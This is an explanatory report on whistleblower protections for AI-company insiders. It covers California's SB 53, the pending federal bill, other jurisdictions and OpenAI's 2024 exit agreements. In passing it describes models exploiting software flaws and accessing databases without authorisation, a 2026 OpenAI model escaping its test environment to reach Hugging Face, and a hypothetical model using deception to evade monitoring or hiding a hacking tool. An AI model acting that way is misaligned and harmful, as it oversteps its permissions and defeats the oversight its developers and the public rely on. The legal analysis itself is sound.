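# Whistleblower reports about AI safety and what governments do with them

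## Why regulators need insiders, and the steps from a warning to an action

A whistleblower is a person inside an organisation, or working for it, who reports its wrongdoing or dangers to the public or to someone able to act. Many laws forbid employers to punish people for certain reports. Lawyers call such a report a protected disclosure and the punishment retaliation, which can be dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or something less visible. In 2025 California passed such a law for people who work at the companies building the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and members of Congress have proposed a federal one. What happens after a report arrives is much less settled. A government office may have a sound warning but little authority or time to act on it. The central question is whether a protected report changes what an AI developer does in that situation.

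### What outsiders cannot see

The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, fine-tune or modify, according to *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A company becomes a frontier developer under the law once it begins training such a model.

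Most of the information a regulator would want about an AI model is held by the company that developed it. Staff test the model before release, for instance on how well it can break into computer systems, and the company largely decides how much of the results to publish. Some models run inside the company for weeks or months before release, when no customer or academic can notice their faults. Near misses are the hardest problems for outsiders to detect, because they cause no harm outside the company that might prompt a complaint. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that the companies know things others do not about what their systems can and cannot do, how adequate their protective measures are, and how large the risks of different harms are. They added that the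 companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments: responding early may entrench policies that do not work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. The danger is also less hypothetical now that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without authorisation. SB 53 relies on developers, who hold much of the expertise, to manage the risks and publish their evidence, while public bodies check the claims. How much checking the law provides is disputed. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the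 Attorney General's own suspicions. The group opposed SB 53 as a national model, so it had reason to stress the gap. But if it is even partly right, insiders are one of the few sources from which the state could learn that a published account is false.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which had not yet been released. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained approval from the joint safety board it ran with OpenAI, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release once it learned of the tests. A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied this, saying that the tests had used no OpenAI model and that a predecessor of the board had reviewed and approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023.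 In 2024, after the article appeared, he reversed the denial. He confirmed that Bing had run small tests in India with an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand. Microsoft's first answer would have misled an official who relied on it, and an official who had not heard of the tests would not have known to ask about them.

Cases from other fields are consistent with this. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020. At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and roughly four in five of those were mid-level employees or executives. In 80 per cent of the cases the wrongdoing was ongoing rather than a single event, and where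 Beri and Baker could date its end, it had typically lasted about three years. However, the sample includes only famous whistleblower cases in which the tip succeeded, so it cannot be used to estimate how often auditors, journalists or inspectors find such wrongdoing by themselves.

Insiders who know about a problem may still keep silent out of loyalty or fear of retaliation, according to earlier whistleblowing research cited in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). At OpenAI, insiders who spoke out also risked losing money.

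### The exit agreements of 2024

On 17 May 2024, Vox published Kelsey Piper's report on the papers that OpenAI gave to departing employees. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Piper described an agreement that barred people from ever criticising the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed broke it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post, says that OpenAI had used such agreements since at least 2017 and that those who signed took on unlimited personal liability for any later damage to the company's finances or reputation.

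Kokotajlo did not sign. He had joined in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress, and had come to think that the company's safety procedures rarely slowed anything down. In 2023 he urged Sam Altman, the chief executive, to "pivot to safety". He said Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". He told the New York Times that he stood to lose roughly $1.7 million, while TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* put the sum at approximately $2 million. In a forum thread that simeon_c had opened to propose compensating him, Kokotajlo said it was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Refusing to sign preserved his right to criticise OpenAI, but he pointed out in the thread that he was still not entirely free to speak, because the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining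 still barred him from disclosing the company's secrets.

OpenAI backed down within a week of the Vox report. It told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed, according to a CNBC article carried by NBC Los Angeles. It promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers and to release former employees from it unless it was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company had released "a majority" of past employees. Altman said that he had not known about the terms and should have, but Gizmodo reported that documents leaked to Vox suggested he and other senior executives had signed papers containing them.

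The obvious explanation for the change is publicity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says the company backed down under media coverage, while the law offered scant protection. A participant in the forum thread quoted Altman as saying that staff had already been revising the paperwork for about a month. Regulators played no part in either account. A complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, came later in 2024.

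The open letter followed on 4 June. Of its thirteen signatories, eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had ties to Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the text. The signatories called on AI companies to accept four commitments:

- to make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits;
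- to set up a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent body;
- to support open criticism, including in public, so long as employees keep trade secrets safe;
- not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories qualified their last demand by accepting that an employee should try an anonymous channel first, once an adequate one exists. OpenAI replied that employees already had ways to express concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline.

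All four of the letter's commitments bind companies. Regulators appear only as recipients of employees' reports, and the letter contains no demand that they do anything with those reports. Kokotajlo's group separately asked lawmakers to regulate the industry. The whistleblower laws also mostly place duties on companies, not on the regulators who receive reports.

### What whistleblower law restrains

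The US model for whistleblower protection is the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers federal employees. Congress has since added similar protections to more than fifty other statutes, some of which cover private companies, as *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. Some statutes only let a whistleblower sue over retaliation, while others also offer a financial reward. Public employees generally have stronger protection than private ones, which matters for AI because private companies build most of the large models, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes. The federal bill for AI workers, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

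A right to sue lets an employee seek a remedy if her company dismisses her for warning an agency about a model. The court decides whether she made a protected report and whether the company dismissed her for it. If she wins, she may get her job back or receive money. The court need not decide whether the model was dangerous, because she usually needs to show only that she had reasonable grounds for her warning, not that it was correct. The company may have released the model while the case was in court.

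The whistleblower provision in the California Legislature's *SB 53* also places its duties on the developer. According to the summary attached to the bill, a developer may not use a rule or contract to stop certain employees from reporting to the Attorney General or federal authorities, and may not retaliate when they do. The provision mentions those authorities only as recipients. Any duty to open, investigate or answer a report, and any power to make the developer change course, would have to come from another rule. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences the reports will have.

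### A violation and a danger

Whistleblowers make two kinds of report. One is a report of a violation, which means that someone has broken a law or a rule. For example, if managers at a developer decide to keep quiet about an incident that the law requires the developer to report to the state, an employee who tells the Attorney General is reporting a violation.

A report of a danger concerns a serious risk, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues give an example from 2026, when an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They imagine that an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body. The employee might have had no violation to report at that point, and they consider it unclear whether existing law would have protected the warning.

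The signatories complained in 2024 that ordinary whistleblower law concentrates on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who advised them without charge, made the same argument to the New York Times. Legislators have since tried to cover both reports of lawbreaking and reports of danger. SB 53 names the two separately. The federal bill instead counts a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger as an "AI violation", according to Legal 500.

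An official can check a reported violation against the law, for example by finding out whether the company sent a required notice on time. A warning of danger is harder to assess because it is a forecast. The official has to judge how likely and how severe the harm would be, often from technical evidence that the company disputes, and may then find that no penalty applies because nobody has broken the law. Yet such a warning can be far more serious than a clear violation, which may involve only a late form. The same facts can support both kinds of report, and a well-advised employee would probably make both.

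### From the warning to the action

Seven things have to happen for a report to change what a developer does through government action. The case of the employee who foresees the break-out can illustrate them.

1. Someone sees the danger. Here a tester notices a hole in the test environment that the model might find.
2. The law protects that person. It has to cover both her job and her kind of warning, and she has to trust it enough to speak.
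3. The warning reaches a recipient, meaning an office that accepts such reports and that she can find.
4. The recipient understands it. Somebody there picks it out from the other mail and grasps why the hole matters.
5. The recipient has a power that fits, such as ordering the company to hand over its test plans or to postpone the test. A power to fine the company for late paperwork would be no help.
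6. The recipient decides to use that power, although the company objects and the evidence is incomplete.
7. All this happens in time, which in this case means before the test begins.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so a strong step cannot make up for a missing one. If no office has the power to act on a warning, better protection for whistleblowers produces more reports but the same outcome. Moderate weaknesses also compound. If, hypothetically, each of the seven steps succeeded nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones had, a warning would get through all of them slightly less than half the time (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48).

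In practice, people often repeat steps. Beri and Baker describe whistleblowing as a drawn-out process with many failed attempts. Half of the people in their sample made their first report to someone inside the organisation, but over 80 per cent made their last report to someone outside it. A person whose report fails can try another recipient, but that takes time, which the seventh step may not allow. The later steps also affect the first ones. One common deterrent, present in at least 40 per cent of Beri and Baker's cases, was doubt that anyone would act on the report. An agency that doesn't act on warnings may therefore receive fewer of them, however well the law protects potential whistleblowers.

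## Which people and which warnings the law protects

California law protects any employee who reports that their employer has broken the law. Only employees with certain safety duties are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. Contractors are not protected in either case.

### Two groups of employees in California

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which predates SB 53, applies to employees in every industry. It forbids employers from retaliating against an employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law. The protection covers reports to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

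SB 53 left that section in place and gave AI employees more violations to report. A frontier developer may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and a large one (with annual revenue above $500 million) must also follow the safety framework it publishes. The Institute for Law & AI regards this as the main success of the whistleblower provisions. Before the Act, a company that misdescribed its safety work might not have broken any law. Now an employee in any department can take good evidence of such a misstatement to the Attorney General.

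The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) limits the right to report a danger to covered employees, defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against these employees for disclosing information if they have reasonable cause to believe that it reveals a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. The danger must come from the developer's activities and result from a catastrophic risk.

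A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the way a frontier developer develops, stores, uses or deploys a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. These are death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

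- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, or in the same way does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Harm caused by a model in combination with other software is excluded if the model did not contribute materially to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

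These terms exclude some large dangers. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths is too small to count, and that hundreds of deaths might not count if they came at different times and through separate channels. The definition also excludes a cyberattack of any scale that a person directs the model to carry out.

The term "critical safety incident" matters here because it determines who is a covered employee. In the whistleblower part of the Act it means any of four events:

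- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or removes them, and this results in death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

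The California Legislature wrote a slightly different definition for the incidents that developers themselves must report to the state. That definition applies only to frontier models and omits property damage from stolen weights, so the whistleblower definition could cover many more people. The Institute for Law & AI notes that anyone who works on information security arguably addresses the risk that stolen weights will cause a loss of property. A narrow reading might cover only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. The Institute thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide. An employee who forecasts AI progress, as Kokotajlo did at OpenAI, might be "assessing" the risk of such incidents or might have no responsibility for them.

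SB 53 protects warnings given before any harm occurs, but only for covered employees and only for dangers above the threshold. The list of incidents determines whose job qualifies, but the warning itself concerns a catastrophic risk, meaning something that may happen in future. Three of the four incidents involve harm that has already happened, which has caused confusion. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, published a comparison of whistleblower laws that wrongly lists SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs. When the newspaper asked Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, whether it protected warnings given before any harm, he said, "I think it would be before or after."

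Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, told the same newspaper that a whistleblower would need a crystal ball to prove how much damage a risk would cause. That overstates the burden, because the employee needs reasonable cause for her belief, not proof. But she still has to form a belief about numbers that nobody can calculate well. The Institute for Law & AI expects this to discourage some people with sound concerns. That seems likely, since an employee has to judge whether a risk meets the threshold before she reports it, and a court judges this only afterwards.

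The Act applies only to frontier developers, and it is not always clear which companies those are. The Institute wrote that, as of 26 January 2026, the only publicly known ones were OpenAI and xAI, but the San Francisco Public Press described Anthropic as one of the large firms subject to the law. California's Labor Code also governs only employment under California law. The definition of a covered employee does not mention former employees. The Act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

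### Whom an employee may tell, and what she can win

A covered employee may warn the Attorney General, federal authorities, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate, discover or correct the problem. She may also use the whistleblower hotline that the Attorney General already runs. The list does not include journalists or California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), although OES receives incident reports from developers and the public. An employee who warned OES about a danger that broke no law could not rely on this provision.

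Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also finds it unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority and whether the list's "Attorney General" means California's or the country's. The question about Congress could matter a great deal to someone who wanted to brief a congressional committee. The question about the Attorney General makes little practical difference, because the US Attorney General would be a federal authority anyway.

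Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an internal process for reporting anonymously. The company must send the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in the report.

An employee may use the internal process if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation. To win a retaliation case, she has to meet the stricter test of reasonable cause. The Institute for Law & AI notes that an employee who meets only the first test could use the process correctly, lose her anonymity, suffer retaliation, and have no claim under this part of the Act.

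If a developer retaliates, SB 53 makes the employee's case easier to prove than an ordinary dismissal claim. The employee first has to show, on the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not, that her protected report was a contributing factor in the developer's action against her. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate and independent reasons.

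A dismissal at OpenAI in January 2026 shows why the burden of proof matters. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell which account is true. Under SB 53, the company would have to prove its reason to a high standard, but only if she had made a protected report. Harm to children who use a product would not normally count as a catastrophic risk, so to be protected she would probably have needed to report a violation of some law.

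A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. In deciding, it must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from asserting their rights. The order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

It is less certain what money she could receive for the harm to herself. Luskin notes that the Act does not specify back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and expects lawsuits over the question. The Institute for Law & AI states that a whistleblower who sued would be entitled to damages. The two views may be compatible, because the Act leaves remedies under other California laws available, and Luskin points to the state's established claim for dismissals that violate public policy.

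The public penalty for retaliation is small. According to the Institute, California's Labor Commissioner can impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation under section 1102.5. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million when developers breach their own duties, for example by failing to publish a required document. For a company with annual revenue just above $500 million, $10,000 is about 0.002 per cent of that revenue. Any real deterrent would therefore depend on employees being willing to sue.

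### How the bill became narrower

Early drafts of SB 53 counted any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer as a potential whistleblower. The San Francisco Public Press found that dozens of lines changed between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final votes. Legislators restricted the protection to employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents and set a higher threshold for what they could report. The exclusion for lawful federal activity also dates from 5 September.

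In June 2025, an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the law protect all employees, contractors and third parties, but the final text was narrower. Wiener's earlier AI bill, SB 1047, would also have protected contractors and advisers, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

It is unclear who asked for the changes. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people and organisations involved. The state Senate released letters in which opponents objected strongly to the whistleblower provisions, but withheld any direct communications with Wiener and his staff. His staff acknowledged discussions with TechNet, an industry group representing AI companies, and "technical assistance" from Anthropic, which later supported the bill publicly. This does not show that either organisation wrote the narrower definition.

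Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the result. He told the newspaper that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly against the companies, and that the developers had legitimate worries about trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI criticizes the narrow definition but also sees an advantage in it, because employees whose jobs cover critical safety incidents are likely to be the best judges of the risks, so their reports should be better informed. A larger group would presumably also send the Attorney General more reports that lead nowhere.

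The trade-secret argument is weaker than it looks because protected reports go only to officials and to people inside the company, and SB 53 exempts the reports to officials from California's public records law. The provision would not protect any employee who gave secrets to a newspaper or a competitor. The argument about knowledge is stronger, but it does not support leaving out contractors. Frontier companies often hire them for safety evaluations and for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults). A contractor who has spent a month red-teaming a model may know more about it than most of the permanent staff.

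Outside organisations that evaluate models also lack protection. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, report that legislators removed it at the last minute. A non-disclosure agreement can therefore stop an evaluator from telling a regulator, or even the developer's own board, that the company has ignored a serious finding. Ganz and Koch consider evaluators the best placed to oversee models because they don't have the conflicting incentives of the company's staff. This may be too generous, since evaluators may depend on developers for access and future work, but that dependence is also a reason to protect them.

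Wiener called the protection for reporting lawful but unsafe practices "a very bold new step". The San Francisco Public Press compared it with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways, which cover any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard, whether or not it breaks a law. The protection did go further than California's general whistleblower law for private employers, section 1102.5, which covers only reports of violations.

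### The federal bill

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would protect more people. Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five other senators from both parties. It would apply to current and former employees and independent contractors. It sets no minimum for computing power or revenue. Its definition of AI covers far more than frontier models but excludes common products that contain AI, such as word processors.

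The bill creates two categories of report, and in both the whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that what they report qualifies. An "AI security vulnerability" is a failure or lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

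The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* uses a test of substantial and specific danger that the Whistleblower Protection Act has used for decades. Sayidali and colleagues say courts have not required the danger to be a catastrophe. They describe the bill as protecting people who disclose such a danger, but its text is slightly narrower, because the violation is the failure to respond to the danger, not the danger itself. The wording fits an employee whose managers have heard and dismissed her concern better than one who reports a hazard to a federal agency before anyone else at the company knows about it. A court might still protect the second employee, but a small change in wording would remove the doubt.

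She could report to an appropriate regulatory official, the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. The bill would also protect reports to a supervisor or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, and testimony in a government investigation.

A whistleblower who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the whistleblower had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue the employer in federal court and ask for a jury. She would have to sue within six years of the retaliation and within three years of learning the relevant facts, with an outer limit of ten years. The initial complaint would follow the procedures of a federal aviation whistleblower law, which gives workers 90 days to file, so the six-year period that Legal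 500 highlights probably helps only those who met that deadline.

Under the bill, a whistleblower who won her case would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The bill offers no financial reward for reporting. No contract could waive these rights, and the employer could not force her into private arbitration first. SB 53 does not ban forced arbitration, as Luskin notes.

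None of this is in force. The bill has been with the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions since its introduction, while Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee. His office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter in which 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, urged the labor committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to back the bill.

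In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as legislation it must pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also said the amendment extended protection to contractors, but the original bill already covered them. Submitting an amendment does not guarantee a vote on it, and many amendments compete for one. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June alone lists more than eighty that senators submitted to the defence bill.

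Grassley tried again in late September, according to Legal 500, this time asking the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. That procedure avoids a long debate, but a single senator can stop it by objecting. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending in early November.

*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft, would also protect whistleblowers, as well as set rules on transparency and independent audits. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican who co-sponsors the whistleblower bill, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft in June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues consider it a step forward "to an extent" but call Grassley's bill the strongest proposal.

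*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. SB 53's publication duties would clearly be at risk. Its whistleblower section might survive if a court treated it as employment law, and section 1102.5 would be safer because it applies to every industry. But if the publication duties were overridden, California employees would have fewer violations to report under either provision.

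### New York, Connecticut and Europe

New York passed its own frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025. The act relies on the state's existing labour law to protect whistleblowers. That law covers people who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It has no threshold of 50 deaths, and the Institute for Law & AI says that significant harm to even one person can be enough. The institute also says that New York, unlike California, protects contractors. Employees must generally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions that include imminent and serious danger.

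Most states protect only reports of lawbreaking, according to Sayidali and colleagues, who name New York as the exception. Connecticut's general whistleblower statute, for example, protects an employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a public body.

In the European Union the report also has to concern a breach of the law, but many more people are protected. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants, volunteers and shareholders, and it also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU AI Act, including breaches that haven't happened yet but that the person reasonably suspects are very likely. People can report to a national authority or to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. In some circumstances the directive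 also protects them if they go public.

The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has protected some warnings of danger since the late 1990s. A worker can qualify for protection by telling a recipient the law recognises that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if nobody has broken a law. In autumn 2026 the British government was consulting on its whistleblowing rules.

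### An engineer's warning before any harm

The employee who foresees that a model will break out of its test environment would fare differently under each of these laws. Suppose she is an engineer at a large frontier developer in San Francisco that will soon test how well a new model can break into computer systems. Her manager learns of the flaw she has found but does not delay the test. A week before the test, she writes to California's Attorney General, and the company fires her.

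Under SB 53 she would first have to show that she is a covered employee. She very likely is if her job is to keep models contained, but if she maintains the company's servers and noticed the flaw by chance, the company will argue that she is not. She would also need reasonable cause to believe that the escape could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Act lists evading the developer's control as a qualifying type of event, but the scale would be harder to show. If she expected the model to break into one company's systems, as the OpenAI model did at Hugging Face, she would need grounds to think that the damage could reach those levels.

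She might do better to report a violation, because then her job title would not matter. The company must follow its published safety framework, so her protection would depend on how specific that framework is. If it promises that staff will verify that a test environment is isolated before a dangerous test, and nobody has done so, she can report the broken promise under section 1102.5. If it promises only in general terms to manage the risk, the company can reply that it has broken nothing, at least until the test begins.

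In New York she would not have to estimate whether the danger could cause 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, and she has already told her manager. The dispute would be over whether the danger was specific enough and whether it threatened public health or safety. A model that got into a hospital's network plainly would threaten public health or safety, but one that only copied a company's data might not.

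The federal bill would suit her case best, but she cannot use it until Congress passes it. Her manager's decision to go ahead would count as a failure to respond to a danger, which the bill covers. Because the bill also covers dangers to national security, she could cite the model's hacking ability even if no one's health were at risk. If the flaw also let outsiders steal the model, she could report a security vulnerability as well.

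If she worked in Paris, she would have to connect the flaw to a duty in the EU AI Act. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that arise during development. She could argue that running the test would very likely breach that duty, though how it applies to an unreleased model is open to dispute. She could also report to the AI Office from San Francisco, but European law would probably not protect her from dismissal under a California contract.

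If she were a contractor, she could still make the same arguments in New York and the EU, and under the federal bill. In California, she would have to persuade a court that she was really an employee, which the Institute for Law & AI thinks is possible for someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract. Otherwise, neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 would protect her, even if she had built the test environment herself.

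## How insider reports check what developers disclose

The engineer in San Francisco would have had her best case in California if her company had broken a specific rule, because any employee may report a violation. How many rules she could point to depends on what the law makes developers disclose, which in most of the United States is very little. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that no broad American law requires developers to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it has caused concrete harm. General laws cover some cases. A publicly traded company has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident that it judges material to investors. Every state requires notice when certain kinds of personal data leak, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. But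 a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anybody.

### The disclosure duties in SB 53

The California Legislature put five disclosure duties into SB 53:

- A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models that its own staff use.
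- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller one need give only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. A large one must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part.
- Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
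- A large developer must send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It does so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets itself.
- No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management of that risk. A large one also may not misstate how well it follows its framework.

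If a large developer fails in any of these duties, the Attorney General can sue it for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Act sets no such penalty for smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk.

The 24-hour warning can go to the police or a public safety agency instead of OES, whichever suits the incident. The Act is not explicit about whether OES must then also receive a report.

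A company also does not have to publish a transparency report about an unreleased model that it keeps for its own staff or lends to an outside organisation for evaluation. The state then depends on the periodic summaries of internal-use risk, which cover only the assessments the company has carried out. In the documents they do publish, companies may black out material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years.

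### From silence to a violation

If a model in ordinary use deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, SB 53 counts this as a critical safety incident even if nobody is harmed. Before 2026, the managers could probably have kept it secret without breaking any law. Now they have 15 days to report it. If they miss the deadline, section 1102.5 protects an engineer in any department who goes to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe that the company filed nothing.

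The whistleblower still needs grounds for thinking that the event met the definition, which refers to catastrophic risk. But the Attorney General's staff can start by simply asking OES whether it received the report.

The engineer cannot easily find out whether the company has reported an incident, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. She might accuse the company of failing to file a report that it did file, or say nothing because she assumes that somebody has filed. The Institute for Law & AI expects the whistleblower protection to give companies a reason to tell their staff when they have reported an incident, since this avoids mistaken reports to the Attorney General. That would be useful, though the Act does not require it.

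Employees can expose false statements in much the same way. For example, a transparency report might state that outside evaluators tested the finished model, when an employee knows that they saw only an earlier version. An official reading the report would have no reason to doubt that sentence among hundreds of others. The employee can point to it and name the people who know what the evaluators received. Without the published sentence, she could complain only that the company should have arranged more testing, which is not a violation.

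Her evidence would also bear on the company's main defence. SB 53 excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. An outsider who finds an error in a safety report can rarely tell whether the company made it in good faith, but an employee may have a message in which a colleague warned managers that the statement was false before they published it.

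The framework is a weaker basis for a report, because the company writes the promises that the state then enforces. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but does not say how strict the measures have to be. Employees can report a broken promise only if the promise was definite, so vague promises are safer for the company under the law than precise ones, although customers and critics may press for precision.

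A company can also change the promises in its framework, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. Employees can report a company that fails to do so. If the company lowers its standards and publishes its justification on time, it has complied, so an employee who thinks the new standard is dangerous has to report a danger rather than a violation.

### Dangers that break no rule

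The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 does not require a company to tell OES about a danger, even a specific and substantial one that could lead to a catastrophe. The company has to report incidents, but the law leaves it to covered employees to decide whether to warn of what might happen.

Some dangers fall outside both arrangements. Suppose researchers run a test designed to provoke deception, and the model hides a working tool for breaking into bank systems. Because the test was meant to elicit such behaviour, the event is not a critical safety incident. The researchers think a criminal gang could use the model to steal $300 million, but this is not a catastrophic risk as defined, because the loss is below $1 billion and people would be directing the theft. The company has published nothing untrue, and its framework covers only catastrophic risks. It therefore does not have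 to report the finding to the state, and a researcher who warned the Attorney General could not rely on SB 53, or on section 1102.5 unless some other law had been broken.

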